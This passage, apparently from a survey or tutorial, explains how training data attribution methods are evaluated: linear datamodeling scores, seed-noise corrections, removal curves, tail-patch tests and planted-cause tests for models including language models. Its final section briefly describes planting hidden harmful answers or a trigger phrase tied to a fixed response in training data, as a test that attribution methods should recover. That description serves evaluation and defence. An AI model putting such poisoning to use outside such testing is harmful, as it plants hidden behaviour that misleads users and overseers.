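The leave-one-out example assumed that removing a passage changes the readout by about 0.001 and that the readout varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05. Keep those numbers, and suppose that the training set has 50,000 examples whose effects simply add up, some positive and some negative. In a random half of the data many of the effects cancel, but what remains is far larger than any single effect. Its standard deviation across subsets is

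0.001 × √(n α(1 − α)) = 0.001 × √(50,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11

That is more than twice the seed noise, whereas the effect of a single example was one-fiftieth of the noise. Each run also tests all 50,000 examples at once.

The table shows the effect of keeping more of the data in each subset. The last column gives the expected Pearson correlation for a perfect method with one run per subset and independent seeds. This equals the standard deviation of the signal divided by the standard deviation of the signal plus noise.

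| Share kept | Standard deviation across subsets | Correlation for a perfect method |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| 90% | 0.067 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 0.022 | 0.41 |
| All but one example | 0.001 | 0.02 |

The bottom row repeats the leave-one-out test, whose value of 0.02 is far too low to be useful. Keeping 10% of the data would give the same signal as keeping 90% if effects were still additive and the noise stayed the same, but that is unlikely for models trained on so little.

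Changing the share of examples kept also changes which effect is measured. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) describes this with a curve. Let g(t) be the average change in the readout from adding a given training example when every other example is present with probability t. The leave-one-out effect is g(1), the half-sampling effect is g(0.5), and the Shapley value is the average of g(t) over all t from 0 to 1. For the duplicates A and B, the curve is g(t) = 1 − t, which gives the same 0, 0.5 and 0.5 as before.

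With ten copies of a fact, the curve is (1 − t)⁹, which is close to zero by t = 1/2. A random half of the data misses all ten copies about once in a thousand draws, so there is only a 9% chance that even one of 100 subsets lacks the fact. If none does, the readouts vary for other reasons, and the LDS for that query measures how well the method predicts that other variation. If the subsets held a tenth of the data, about 35% of them would lack the fact.

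So for a corpus with a lot of repetition, there is a case for keeping much less than half. But as the subsets shrink, the retrained models resemble the deployed one less. This is a concern even at one half, since the user wants an explanation of a model trained on all the data. The mismatch can also bias a comparison between methods. In the experiments on seed noise described next, the TRAK scores came from models trained on random halves of the data, like the models whose behavior they were used to predict, while the scores for the other methods came from models trained on all of it.

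### Seed noise lowers the score

Training twice on the same subset gives two different readouts. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows how much this variation lowers the LDS and how to correct for it.

For one query, let F(S) be the expected readout after training on subset S, averaged over all possible seeds. Its variance across subsets, σ_F², is the signal that an attribution method should predict. The variance between seeds on the same subset, σ_ε², is noise. Call their ratio λ = σ_ε²/σ_F². Averaging over R seeds reduces the noise variance to σ_ε²/R. What remains has no connection with the method's predictions, so on average it doesn't change their covariance with the readouts. But it does spread the readouts out, and the correlation divides by that spread. The Pearson version of the LDS therefore shrinks:

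measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

The true correlation is between the predictions and F(S). Drawing more subsets doesn't help, because the measured correlation converges to the shrunken value rather than the true one.

Vary and colleagues estimated λ on three tasks, with 20 or 40 seeds for each of 300 or 400 subsets. The table applies the formula to a method whose true correlation is 0.50, using the median λ over queries.

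| Task | Median λ | R = 1 | R = 5 | R = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small image network | 3.43 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 small | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The image networks start from random weights, while the two language models start from a fixed pretrained checkpoint and only the fine-tuning varies. This probably explains part of the gap. All three sets of runs used half the data, so the values of λ may not hold for other fractions.

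Benchmarks commonly use five seeds per subset, and some use fewer. The published benchmarks in quanda include 100 subsets with one trained model for each, so R = 1. If quanda's CIFAR-10 benchmark is as noisy as the one in the table, a method with a true correlation of 0.50 would score about 0.25.

The correction needs at least two seeds per subset:

1. For each subset, compute the variance of the readout across seeds. Average these variances over subsets to estimate σ_ε².
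2. Compute the variance of the seed-averaged readouts across subsets, and subtract σ_ε²/R. The remainder estimates σ_F².
3. Divide the covariance between predictions and readouts by the standard deviation of the predictions times σ_F.

With the CIFAR-10 ratio, two seeds and σ_F² set to 1, the averaged readouts have a variance of 1 + 3.43/2 = 2.715, and a true correlation of 0.50 appears as 0.30. Step 1 shows that 1.715 of this variance is noise, so we can recover the 0.50 by multiplying 0.30 by √2.715. Charles Spearman published this correction in 1904.

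The correction also changes how an evaluator should divide a fixed number of training runs between seeds and subsets. Without it, each extra seed reduces the shrinkage but leaves fewer runs for drawing subsets. Vary and colleagues show that with the best balance between the two, the bound on the typical error falls with the cube root of the number of runs, so halving the bound takes eight times as many runs. With the correction and a fixed number of seeds, the bound falls with the square root, and halving it takes four times as many. On CIFAR-10, given enough subsets, two seeds with the correction came closer to the true value than 20 seeds without it. An evaluator with 200 runs should therefore probably train two models on each of 100 subsets, rather than five on each of 40.

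Most published scores include the shrinkage, so a corrected score for a new method would look too good next to them. Vary and colleagues therefore shrink the corrected value again, using R = 5 in the formula. They recovered the ordinary five-seed score from two seeds per subset as accurately as from five, with two to five times fewer training runs.

The formula holds for Pearson correlation, while the LDS uses Spearman. If the predictions and readouts follow a joint normal distribution, one converts into the other:

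Spearman = (6/π) arcsin(Pearson/2)

The conversion turns a Pearson correlation of 0.50 into a Spearman correlation of 0.48. Across 220 combinations of task, method and number of seeds, it was off by less than 0.006 on average over queries, although the WikiText-2 readouts were visibly not normal. The correction is incomplete for very noisy queries because Vary and colleagues don't let the estimated signal variance fall below a quarter of the observed variance. This limit keeps the result from becoming extremely large but leaves some shrinkage when λ/R is above 3.

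Seed noise doesn't explain every low LDS. On WikiText-2, Vary and colleagues measured a five-seed LDS of 0.464, averaged over ten models, for EK-FAC, a version of influence functions that approximates the Hessian efficiently. With λ at 0.39, correcting for the noise would raise this to only about 0.48. Most of the remaining gap from 1 must come from errors in EK-FAC's scores, or from training examples whose effects aren't additive.

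### Bias from too few subsets

A Spearman correlation from a small sample is also slightly wrong on average. Let ρ be the correlation over all possible subsets, and let τ be Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of subsets that the method puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. With M subsets, the expected error is

3(τ − ρ)/(M + 1)

When the correlation is positive, τ is usually smaller than ρ, so the bias is usually negative. For normally distributed data with a Pearson correlation of 0.50, ρ is 0.48 and τ is 0.33, and the bias is about −0.09 with 4 subsets, −0.014 with 32 and −0.004 with 100.

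An error of 0.004 sounds negligible, and for a single query it would be lost in the random variation. But the LDS averages over many queries, 2,000 in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Averaging removes much of the random variation and none of the bias, and in those experiments the bias was the larger part of the error. Wassily Hoeffding gave an unbiased estimator in 1948, which works for three or more subsets. Writing ρ̂ and τ̂ for the values in the sample, it is

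((M + 1)ρ̂ − 3τ̂)/(M − 2)

With a version of this estimator, Vary and colleagues needed only 32 subsets to match the accuracy of 96. With 4 subsets, the typical error was 3.2% of the score they got from all 300.

The second figure is less impressive than it seems. Each subset's readout was averaged over 40 seeds, so 4 subsets required 160 training runs, and the TRAK scores being tested were averaged over 100 separate computations. The reference score also came from the same collection of 300 subsets. The reduction in subsets is real and also appeared with five seeds and other methods, but an evaluator with only four training runs can't expect similar accuracy.

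### What this does to rankings

For a single query, the evaluator scores every method against the same readouts with the same λ, so seed noise shrinks all their expected correlations by the same factor and doesn't change their order. The order can change when the evaluator averages over queries. Suppose a benchmark has two queries, one with λ = 0 and one with λ = 8, and uses a single seed per subset. Correlations on the second query shrink to a third.

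| | Query with λ = 0 | Query with λ = 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method X, true | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Method Y, true | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Method X, measured | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Method Y, measured | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

Method Y predicts better on average, but method X scores higher because the noisy query contributes little to the average. How often this happens in real benchmarks depends on how much λ varies between queries and whether methods do well on different queries. Correcting each query's score before averaging avoids the problem.

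Comparisons between datasets go wrong more easily. With five seeds, a true correlation of 0.50 comes out as 0.39 on CIFAR-10 and 0.49 on QNLI, only because the noise differs. Someone comparing the two numbers might wrongly conclude that the method works better on text than on images.

The attribution scores are noisy too. They depend on the seed used to train the model, and many methods add more randomness, for instance by compressing gradients with a random projection. The usual remedy is to average the scores from an ensemble of E separately trained models. If c is the ratio of noise to signal in the predictions from one model, the ensemble's correlation is roughly its limit as E grows, divided by √(1 + c/E).

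So unequal ensembles can reverse a ranking too. Suppose one method has a limit of 0.50 and c = 1, and another has a limit of 0.45 and c = 0.1. With one model each, they score 0.35 and 0.43. With ten models each, they score 0.48 and 0.45. If a paper tests the first method with ten models and the second with one, readers can't tell how much of the first method's lead comes from its larger ensemble. The count of models can also mislead, because a TRAK score often combines several models already. An ensemble of ten TRAK scores that each combine 20 models uses 200 models.

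Measuring c takes only a few repetitions. Multiplying the correlation of a K-model ensemble by √((1 + c/K)/(1 + c/E)) predicts that of an E-model ensemble. Vary and colleagues used two repetitions to predict the LDS of larger ensembles to within 0.008 on all three tasks. The one exception was the single-model version of TRAK on CIFAR-10, which needed five. An evaluator can therefore compare all the methods at the same ensemble size without computing every large ensemble. The right size depends on the use. For explaining one deployed model, the method that scores highest with a single model may be the better choice.

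### What adding up the scores loses

The LDS adds up scores, so it relies on the same additivity that nearly all attribution methods assume. Shapley values and datamodels take it as an axiom. Influence functions assume it less explicitly, because they treat the loss as a linear function of the weights on the training examples, which means the effects of several changes add up.

The duplicate example shows a drawback of the assumption. Suppose A and B are each included in the training set independently with probability one half. (The LDS fixes the subset size instead, which makes little difference in a large dataset.) The readout is 0 when A and B are both missing and 1 in the other three cases.

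| Scores for A and B | Predictions for neither, A, B, both | Correlation with the readout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | None |
| 1 and 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.82 |

The scores in the top row are the exact leave-one-out effects, but they give the same prediction for every subset, so they predict nothing. Scores that credit only one of the two copies reach a Pearson correlation of 0.58. Equal scores are the best possible, and they reach only 0.82, even with no noise and unlimited subsets. This is because the sum of the scores rises as much from one copy to two as from none to one, while the readout doesn't. The best possible correlation falls to 0.43 when subsets keep 90% of the examples and rises to 0.97 when they keep 10%.

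On this example, the leave-one-out test favours the zeros in the top row, so it and the LDS can disagree because the data is redundant, without either measure being wrong.

The opposite problem arises when two examples help the model only if both are present. The ceiling is again 0.82 when the evaluator keeps half the data. But here it rises as the evaluator keeps more, reaching 0.97 at 90%, so no single share suits both kinds of dependence.

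Heidari and colleagues prove a general limitation of methods that assign each example a fixed score and add the scores. Under these methods, each example changes the prediction by the same amount regardless of what else is in the training set. The curve g(t) is then flat, so leave-one-out, half-sampling and Shapley values are all equal, although the true values can differ widely.

Heidari and colleagues also measured how much is lost on a task designed to contain strong dependence. A small transformer had to chain three arithmetic steps, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. For each chain, two of the steps depended on training data that could be removed, and three interchangeable groups of examples taught each of these steps. There were 24 groups in all, which allows almost 17 million different training sets. They trained models from scratch on subsets of the groups, fitted several datamodels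 to the results, and tested the datamodels on held-out subsets.

With 1,024 subsets, the linear datamodel had a normalised error of 0.669, on a scale where always predicting the average normally gives 1. A tensor-network datamodel, a compact formula that multiplies terms for different groups as well as adding them, had an error of 0.071. Multiplying terms lets the effect of one group depend on which others are present. Going from 512 to 1,024 subsets had reduced the linear datamodel's error only from 0.687 to 0.669, so more training runs would hardly have helped it. The linear datamodel also had about twice the tensor network's error in predicting the effect of removing all the groups that teach one step together.

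The loss was smaller on less artificial tasks. When Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on facts about sport and music, the linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance in unseen outcomes and a single tensor network explained 67%. On a news-classification task the differences were slight, and simpler formulas did better over the range of budgets. Heidari and colleagues compared only formulas fitted to retraining results, so the experiments don't directly test influence functions or TRAK. An evaluator could still check for a similar loss by dividing the training data into a few dozen groups and fitting a linear and a more flexible datamodel to the same runs. If the flexible one predicts much better, part of every method's shortfall on the LDS comes from summing the examples' scores and would remain even with the best possible scores.

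### Attributes that survive the removal of half the data

In *Concept-TRAK*, Park, Lai and colleagues (2025) reject the LDS for their purpose, which is to attribute a single concept in a generated image instead of the whole image. They work with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. If a model generates a pencil drawing of Pikachu, for instance, the character's owner cares about the training images that taught the model Pikachu, not about the other pencil drawings in the training data.

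They object that if an attribute appears in more than half of the training images, many examples of it remain after half of the data is removed. The model can learn the attribute from a small number of images, so its ability to produce the attribute hardly changes, and the test underestimates the influence of the images that show it. They add that the true effect is far from linear and changes sharply only after enough of the examples are removed.

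They mistakenly describe the LDS as removing the most influential half of the data. The subsets are random, but this makes the objection stronger. Suppose that 18,000 of 30,000 images show people smiling. Removing the 15,000 most influential images could leave as few as 3,000 smiling images. A random half leaves about 9,000, and the number varies by only about 40 from one subset to the next, so the model always has more than enough examples to learn about smiling.

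Whether this amounts to underestimating influence depends on the claim. If the model would still produce smiles after losing any half of the data, then no short list of images is necessary for them, and an explanation that claims otherwise is wrong. But the LDS at one half is a poor test of an explanation of where the model learned to draw smiles. Much smaller subsets would help in principle, but the training time is harder to avoid. Park, Lai and colleagues estimate that training one barely adequate text-to-image model takes about 8 days on a single GPU, so even 64 subsets with one seed each would take over 500 GPU-days.

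The Concept-TRAK paper proposes checking directly whether the highest-ranked training images contain the concept. One experiment trained a model on red circles, blue circles and blue triangles, then had it generate red triangles. Each method picked the ten training images most responsible for the output. When the concept was colour, 90% of Concept-TRAK's picks were red. D-TRAK and DAS, another attribution method for diffusion models, picked only blue triangles. The comparison isn't quite equal, because Concept-TRAK was given the concept to look for, while the others had to attribute the whole image.

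The check needs no retraining, and it catches clear failures, such as a method that returns only blue shapes to explain the colour red. Passing it is much weaker evidence, because a program that sorted the training images by colour would get a perfect score without using the model. The check therefore doesn't test the causal question that the LDS was meant to answer, so it can't replace the LDS for causal explanations.

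### The few examples that a user sees

The LDS evaluates a method's scores for all training examples, but a user sees perhaps ten of them. A method can therefore have a high LDS and still select those ten poorly, or the reverse.

If ten of the 50,000 examples discussed earlier had an effect of 0.01 each, and the rest had effects of about 0.001, those ten would be the correct explanation. But they would account for only 2% of the variance between random halves of the data, because the other 49,990 are so numerous. This calculation assumes that effects add up and that there is no seed noise.

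- A method that scores the 49,990 perfectly but gives the ten a score of zero has a Pearson correlation of 0.99. Every example on the list it shows the user is wrong.
- A method that scores the ten perfectly and gives everything else a score of zero has a correlation of 0.14. Its list is exactly right.

Real methods are seldom this lopsided, and a method that predicts thousands of small effects well will often find the large ones too. But the LDS doesn't test this, and one method could score a few hundredths higher than another entirely because of examples that no user will ever see. Testing the list itself requires deleting the highest-ranked examples and retraining, which Bae, Lin and colleagues did in addition to measuring the LDS.

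## Removing or adding the top-ranked examples

To test the list of examples that a user sees, an evaluator can delete those examples from the training data, retrain the model and measure how much the readout changes. The result depends only on which examples a method ranks highest. The evaluator can also train the finished model a little more on the listed examples, which takes far less compute but tests a different claim.

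### The removal curve

1. Choose the queries and the readout, and rank the training examples for each query with every method under comparison.
2. For several values of k, such as 10, 100 and 1,000, delete the k highest-ranked examples and retrain with several seeds.
3. Using the same seeds, retrain on the full data, and again after deleting k random examples.
4. Average the readouts over seeds, take the difference from the full-data average, and plot it against k, with one line for each method and one for the random deletions.

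Park and colleagues drew such curves for CLIP models trained on captioned photographs. They measured the cosine similarity between the model's vectors for an image and its caption, averaged over 100 target pairs and ten retrainings. Removing the 400 training pairs that TRAK ranked highest, less than 0.5% of the data, lowered the similarity by 0.36. Removing the pairs that TracIn ranked highest had no significant effect. Removing the 400 pairs closest to the target in the model's vector space lowered the similarity by only 0.11, so closeness in that space was a poor guide to which training pairs the result depended on.

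Retraining with several seeds averages out noise in the measured effect, but the ranking may still come from a single model. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) reports that most attribution methods give very different estimates when the seed, data order or batch size changes. A list from one model may therefore be wrong for retrained models even if it was right for the original. When the claim is about the training recipe, it makes sense to average the attribution scores over several models as well.

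The test takes a lot of compute because every combination of method, query and k needs its own training runs, and evaluators can't reuse those runs for another method, as they can with the LDS. With 50 queries, four methods, three values of k and eight seeds, the test needs 4,800 runs plus controls. Evaluators often delete the lists for all the queries together, which cuts the 4,800 to 96, but then examples deleted for one query may affect the results for another.

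### Flipped predictions and rising loss

One readout is whether the model changes its answer. Ilyas and colleagues used this in *Datamodels* (2022) to find brittle predictions, which change when a small part of the training data is removed. If effects add up, the scores can be used to predict how many examples must be removed to change the answer. Suppose the scores estimate how much each example adds to the correct class's lead over its closest rival. The lead is 1.5, and the four highest scores are 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Removing the first three examples should reduce the lead by 1.4, leaving the prediction unchanged. Removing all four should reduce it by 1.6 and flip the prediction. The evaluator removes all four and retrains the model to check.

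Repeating this test for many queries gives the share of predictions that flip after removing at most k training examples. A better method finds smaller sets whose removal flips the prediction. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues found that TRAK scores from 100 models were about as effective at finding these sets as datamodels fitted to 50,000 models.

A successful flip proves that a set of that size exists, but a smaller one might also have worked. If the prediction doesn't flip, such a set may still exist, because the method may have missed the right examples. Flips are also a coarse measure. A prediction whose lead falls from 5 to 1 counts as unchanged, while one with a lead of 0.1 may flip when the model is retrained with a new seed, even if no examples are removed.

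Measuring the loss avoids the first problem. Li and colleagues retrained GPT2-small after removing between 128 and 58,146 of its 232,585 blocks of WikiText-103. They recorded the change in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, for ten queries and three seeds.

| Blocks removed | Highest-ranked by LoRIF | Highest-ranked by LoGRA | Lowest-ranked by LoRIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | +0.90 | −0.07 |
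| 1% | +2.87 | +2.77 | −0.68 |
| 10% | +7.87 | +7.63 | −2.65 |
| 25% | +13.11 | +12.71 | −4.25 |

The last column is useful because it covers something the LDS can't test. The method predicts that the lowest-ranked blocks are harmful, and perplexity did fall without them.

The table also shows that the effect is concentrated in the highest-ranked blocks. The top 128 raised perplexity by about 0.007 each, roughly 30 times the per-block average for the top 25%. The two methods are much harder to tell apart. For the highest-ranked blocks, the 95% interval for the difference between them excludes zero only at 25%, and that result is based on only ten queries.

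### Keeping the list and scrambling the rest

Deleting the top-ranked examples tests whether they are necessary for the model's answer. To test whether they are sufficient, the evaluator can keep them unchanged, scramble the labels of all the other examples, and retrain. If the model still gives its original answer, the top-ranked examples can support that answer without the other examples' original labels. The dataset size, inputs and number of training steps stay the same, so a change in the answer can't come from having less data.

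Scrambling labels removes information, but it can also add false information. If the list contains one of two duplicates, the other will probably get the wrong label and contradict it, so the model's answer may change even though the listed example would have been enough on its own. The test can also be too easy to pass. When the only reliable labels belong to a few dozen pictures of cats, almost any such pictures might teach the model to recognise a cat, so the evaluator should also try keeping the correct labels on randomly chosen cat pictures. Finally, scrambling suits classification better than language modelling, where every word is a label for the words before it.

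### Deleting the sources of 50 facts

The most informative removal experiment on text uses FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark built from sentences in Wikipedia abstracts. Each training example is a sentence with the subject or object hidden, and annotations mark which examples state which fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Steven Yu and colleagues fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter language model, on about 1.56 million of these examples. They chose 50 facts that the model got wrong before this training and right afterwards.

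They then removed 2,000, 5,000 or 11,522 examples, taking the next-ranked example for each fact in turn so that every method removed the same number. Even the largest removal was only 0.7% of the data. In total, 11,522 examples state at least one of the 50 facts, so at that size the removal set based on the annotations contains all of them.

The experiment compared published versions of three gradient methods with modified ones. One modification concerns the gradient of the training example. For a word that the model predicts with probability p,

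gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log(p/(1 − p))

At p = 0.99, the factor 1 − p is 0.01, so the usual loss gives a tiny gradient, and therefore a low score, to an example that the model has learned well, even if the model learned the fact from it. Switching to log-odds removes the factor. TRAK already uses log-odds, but the published version then multiplies each example's score by an average of 1 − p, which puts the factor back. The other modification scores an example by its ten highest-scoring word positions instead of all of them. TRAK's scores don't break down by position, so only the log-odds change applies to it.

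The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points. The last two columns are for the largest removal. The related facts are 5,797 other facts that share a relation, such as place of birth, with one of the 50.

| Ranking | 2,000 removed | 5,000 removed | 11,522 removed | Fact-stating examples removed | Drop on related facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, published | 9 | 10 | 8 | 13% | 4.2 |
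| TRAK, log-odds | 13 | 28 | 40 | 24% | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC, published | 13 | 25 | 30 | 17% | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, both changes | 20 | 32 | 46 | 28% | 13.9 |
| Grad-Dot, published | 3 | 7 | 7 | 8% | 3.1 |
| Grad-Dot, both changes | 11 | 16 | 23 | 18% | 7.7 |
| BM25 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 76% | 2.4 |
| All fact-stating examples | 4 | 4 | 9 | 100% | 1.1 |

Grad-Dot is the plain gradient dot product. Most of the improvement came from the log-odds change, since further restricting the method to the top ten positions changed the results by at most six points in either direction.

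Removing every example that states the facts lowered the score by only 9 points, while removing the examples ranked highest by the modified EK-FAC lowered it by 46, although these included just 28% of the fact-stating examples. Park and colleagues, who first ran this experiment, suggest several reasons. The annotations may miss some sources. The model may combine facts, for instance that the largest pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt. Or it may learn a pattern, and call a person from Korea "Korean" after training on an example that calls a person from Bulgaria "Bulgarian". Many of these facts may also have been in mT5's original training data, so that it mainly needed to learn how to answer in this format, but removing fine-tuning data can't test this.

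The column for related facts supports the pattern explanation. Yu and colleagues report that some of the top-ranked examples teach the form of answer a relation requires. Removing them damages every fact of that kind. Subtracting the drop on related facts roughly estimates the damage specific to the 50: about 32 points for the modified EK-FAC, 28 for TRAK with log-odds, 15 for the modified Grad-Dot and 13 for BM25. EK-FAC and TRAK keep a clear lead, but Grad-Dot's advantage over BM25 nearly disappears.

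Control models retrained on all the data answered only 86% of the 50 facts correctly on average, because the facts were ones that a model with another seed happened to get right. Park and colleagues had measured drops from 100%, and reported drops of 34% for TRAK, 10% for BM25 and 12% for the fact-stating examples. If their models had a similar shortfall, removing the BM25 or fact-stating examples may have had no effect. TRAK's drop would still be larger than BM25's, since the shortfall is common to both. But Park and colleagues removed the union of each fact's top 500 examples, and in Yu and colleagues' runs that union ranged from 4,800 to 18,200 examples depending on the method. Unequal removals may therefore explain part of the gap between TRAK and BM25.

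The newer results also have limits. They all depend on the same 50 facts, so each fact counts for two percentage points. The gradient methods were tested with eight retraining seeds at each size, while BM25 and the fact-stating examples were tested with at most three. BM25's 15-point result has a standard error of 5 points.

### What else a deletion changes

Deleting examples of one class makes the model less likely to predict that class, whatever the examples contain. If an evaluator randomly deletes 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 5,000 training images of cats, cats become 20% rarer relative to every other class, and a model that reflects these frequencies multiplies its odds for "cat" by 0.8. A prediction that favoured "cat" over "dog" by 1.2 to 1 now favours "dog", since 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, even though the deleted images had no special connection with the query.

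Attribution methods tend to rank examples of the query's own class highest, as Park and colleagues observed for TRAK, so removing their top picks shifts the class frequencies in this way. Random examples from the whole dataset are too weak a control, because only a tenth of them would be cats. The control should be k random cats, or more exactly, random examples in the same class proportions as the method's picks. For facts, it should be random training examples about the same relation. Measuring accuracy on related facts is a partial substitute, since it detects general damage but doesn't measure how much a random deletion would have caused.

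Li and colleagues point out that deleting examples also shortens training, because a fixed number of passes through less data takes fewer steps. Some of the 13-point rise in perplexity after removing a quarter of the data therefore probably comes from less training. Comparing two methods at the same k avoids this problem, as does comparing a method with random deletion of the same number of examples.

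### Redundancy and the choice of k

Suppose the training set contains ten copies of a fact, and the model answers correctly if at least one remains. A method that ranks nine copies and one irrelevant passage in its top ten scores zero on the removal test at k = 10, because one copy is still in the training set. A method that ranks all ten copies in its top ten gets the full score. The two lists are nearly the same and almost equally good as explanations, but one gets the lowest possible score and the other the highest. At k = 5, both methods score zero because at least five copies remain.

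A list of true sources can therefore fail the test when other true sources remain in the data. A flat curve at small k doesn't show that the listed examples had no influence. One remedy is to cluster near-duplicates or paraphrases before ranking, then delete whole clusters. The test then measures the influence of the source material as a whole, which may be closer to what the user wanted to know.

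The order of methods can also depend on k. In the FTRACE-TREX table, published TRAK beats BM25 9 to 3 at the smallest removal size and loses 8 to 15 at the largest. Given the standard errors, the second gap could be due to chance, but a benchmark that reported only one size would still have had a different winner depending on which size it used. Evaluators should choose the values of k beforehand and show the entire curve.

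Those values should include the length of the list that the user will see. The FTRACE-TREX experiment removes 40, 100 or 230 examples per fact. A user is unlikely to read 230 passages to understand one answer, and good results at that size don't show that the first ten are well chosen. The result also doesn't reflect examples ranked just below the cutoff, however important they are.

A large drop doesn't show that every deleted example mattered. If only three of 100 examples were responsible, the curve at k = 100 looks the same as if all 100 had contributed. To find which ones mattered, the evaluator can restore the examples one block at a time, retrain after each, and delete a block again only if restoring it brings the answer back. If the training data is redundant, there may be several such minimal sets, and this search finds only one.

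### One more training step

Retraining is impractical for most large language models. The tail-patch test takes less compute. It measures how much the answer's probability rises after one extra training step on a passage. Chang and colleagues average this rise over the top ten passages for each query, starting from a fresh copy of the finished model for each passage. TrackStar beat BM25 on this test in the C4 experiments.

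The score depends partly on how confident the model already was. A small change in log-odds changes the probability by about p(1 − p) times as much, where p is the starting probability. If a step adds 0.1 to the log-odds, the probability rises by 0.016 from p = 0.2 but only by 0.005 from p = 0.95. Chang and colleagues found that facts the model got wrong were much easier to patch than facts it got right. The same was true when BM25 chose the passages, so the difference didn't come from better retrieval. Evaluators should compare methods on the same queries and report right and wrong answers separately.

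*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes a version that uses less compute, which puts all k examples into one batch and takes a single step. For a small step with plain gradient descent, the two versions give nearly the same result, because the gradient of the batch is the average of the individual gradients. The results can differ with larger steps or with optimisers that rescale each parameter's gradient.

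Li and colleagues used the batch version on two large models, with 1,000 generated responses as queries. On OLMo-3-7B, the average rise in probability was 0.14% for similarity between internal representations, 0.41% for gradient dot products, 0.55% for LoGRA and 0.99% for the best version of LoRIF. On Apertus-70B, it was 0.18% for LoGRA and 0.39% for LoRIF. The two models' scores aren't comparable, because Li and colleagues tuned the learning rate by hand for each model, and a higher learning rate alone would usually raise the scores. They also used batches of 8 examples for one model and 48 for the other.

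They defend the test by comparing it with the LDS on GPT2-small, where running both was feasible. Across methods and settings, the two scores rose together almost linearly. Representation similarity, the only method that doesn't use gradients, fit this pattern least well. The result therefore supports using tail-patch to choose between versions of a gradient method, but it gives little reason to trust tail-patch for comparing gradient methods with text search.

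### Checking the step against retraining

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) compared the test with actual removal. Their method, DABGO, makes two copies of the finished model, then trains one to make the generated text more likely and the other to make it less likely. It ranks training examples by how much their loss differs between the two copies. The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on Wikipedia abstracts and on books from Project Gutenberg.

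Their tail-patch score is the absolute change in the text's probability, as a percentage of its original value.

| Passages chosen by | Wikipedia, k = 1 | Wikipedia, k = 10 | Gutenberg, k = 1 | Gutenberg, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.6 | 8.8 | 42.9 | 50.0 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 57.0 | 75.7 | 103.0 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 8.9 | 61.7 | 56.2 |
| Gecko, a text-embedding model | 43.5 | 29.9 | 127.5 | 215.8 |
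| DABGO | 133.8 | 77.7 | 98.3 | 355.1 |

On Wikipedia at k = 10, TrackStar does no better than random passages, and BM25 does much better than TrackStar. Chang and colleagues found the reverse, but the experiments differ in model size, in the version of TrackStar, and in the query, which was a whole generated sentence here and a short factual answer in theirs. The score also uses the absolute value of the change in probability, so passages that make the text less likely raise it too. On Gutenberg, random passages change the probability by 43% or more, so a raw score there means little unless it is compared with the score for random passages. *STRIDE* (2026) includes this comparison in its score by subtracting the change that random examples produce.

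To validate the score, Berdoz and colleagues removed the top 20, 50 or 100 examples for four generated Gutenberg texts and retrained the model. Removing DABGO's choices consistently led to a higher loss than removing those of BM25, TrackStar or Gecko. DABGO was also well ahead in the tail-patch results at k = 20. But four texts from one small model are weak evidence that the score can substitute for retraining. Berdoz and colleagues also measured the rise in loss from the original model rather than from a control retrained on all the data, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though this doesn't explain the differences between methods.

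### Text that could teach the answer

A training step on a passage shows what the model can learn from it now, but may reveal little about how the model first learned the answer. Suppose someone writes a new sentence saying that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. One step on it would probably raise the probability of that answer, perhaps more than a step on any passage in C4 would. But the sentence can't have caused the original answer, because it wasn't in the training data.

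The opposite error is just as likely. A passage that the model learned early and now predicts almost perfectly gets a tail-patch score near zero, even if the model would never have known the fact without it. The log-odds change in the FTRACE-TREX experiment raises the scores of such well-learned examples, and removing them did more damage. The same change might well lower a method's tail-patch score, and an evaluator relying on tail-patch scores would then reject an improvement.

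An evaluator who has to use the test can measure the first error with passages that state the answer but were not in the training data. If a training step on these passages raises the answer's probability as much as a step on the retrieved passages, a high score is not evidence that the model learned the answer from its training examples. To measure the second error, the evaluator has to know where the model learned the answer, and this is rarely possible unless the evaluator added that information to the training data.

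## Recovering causes planted in the training data

An evaluator who writes part of the training data knows in advance which examples a correct explanation should list. Suppose a model answers a question about an invented person, and only ten documents, all written by the evaluator, mention that person. If a method ranks other documents above those ten, it has probably made a mistake. This test needs one trained model instead of hundreds. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) supplies a synthetic set of facts with its library of attribution methods, and describes the test as a proxy to use when a model is too large to retrain many times.

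1. Choose a behaviour that the model doesn't already show, and write or alter training examples to produce it.
2. Train the model on data that includes these examples. Train a control model without them, and confirm that it doesn't show the behaviour.
3. Use outputs that show the behaviour as queries, and rank the whole training set for each one.
4. Measure how close the planted examples come to the top.

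An evaluator can flip the labels of some training images, hide a few harmful answers among thousands of harmless conversations, or pair an odd trigger phrase with a fixed response. To plant facts, the evaluator can invent functions or rules that no earlier training data could contain.

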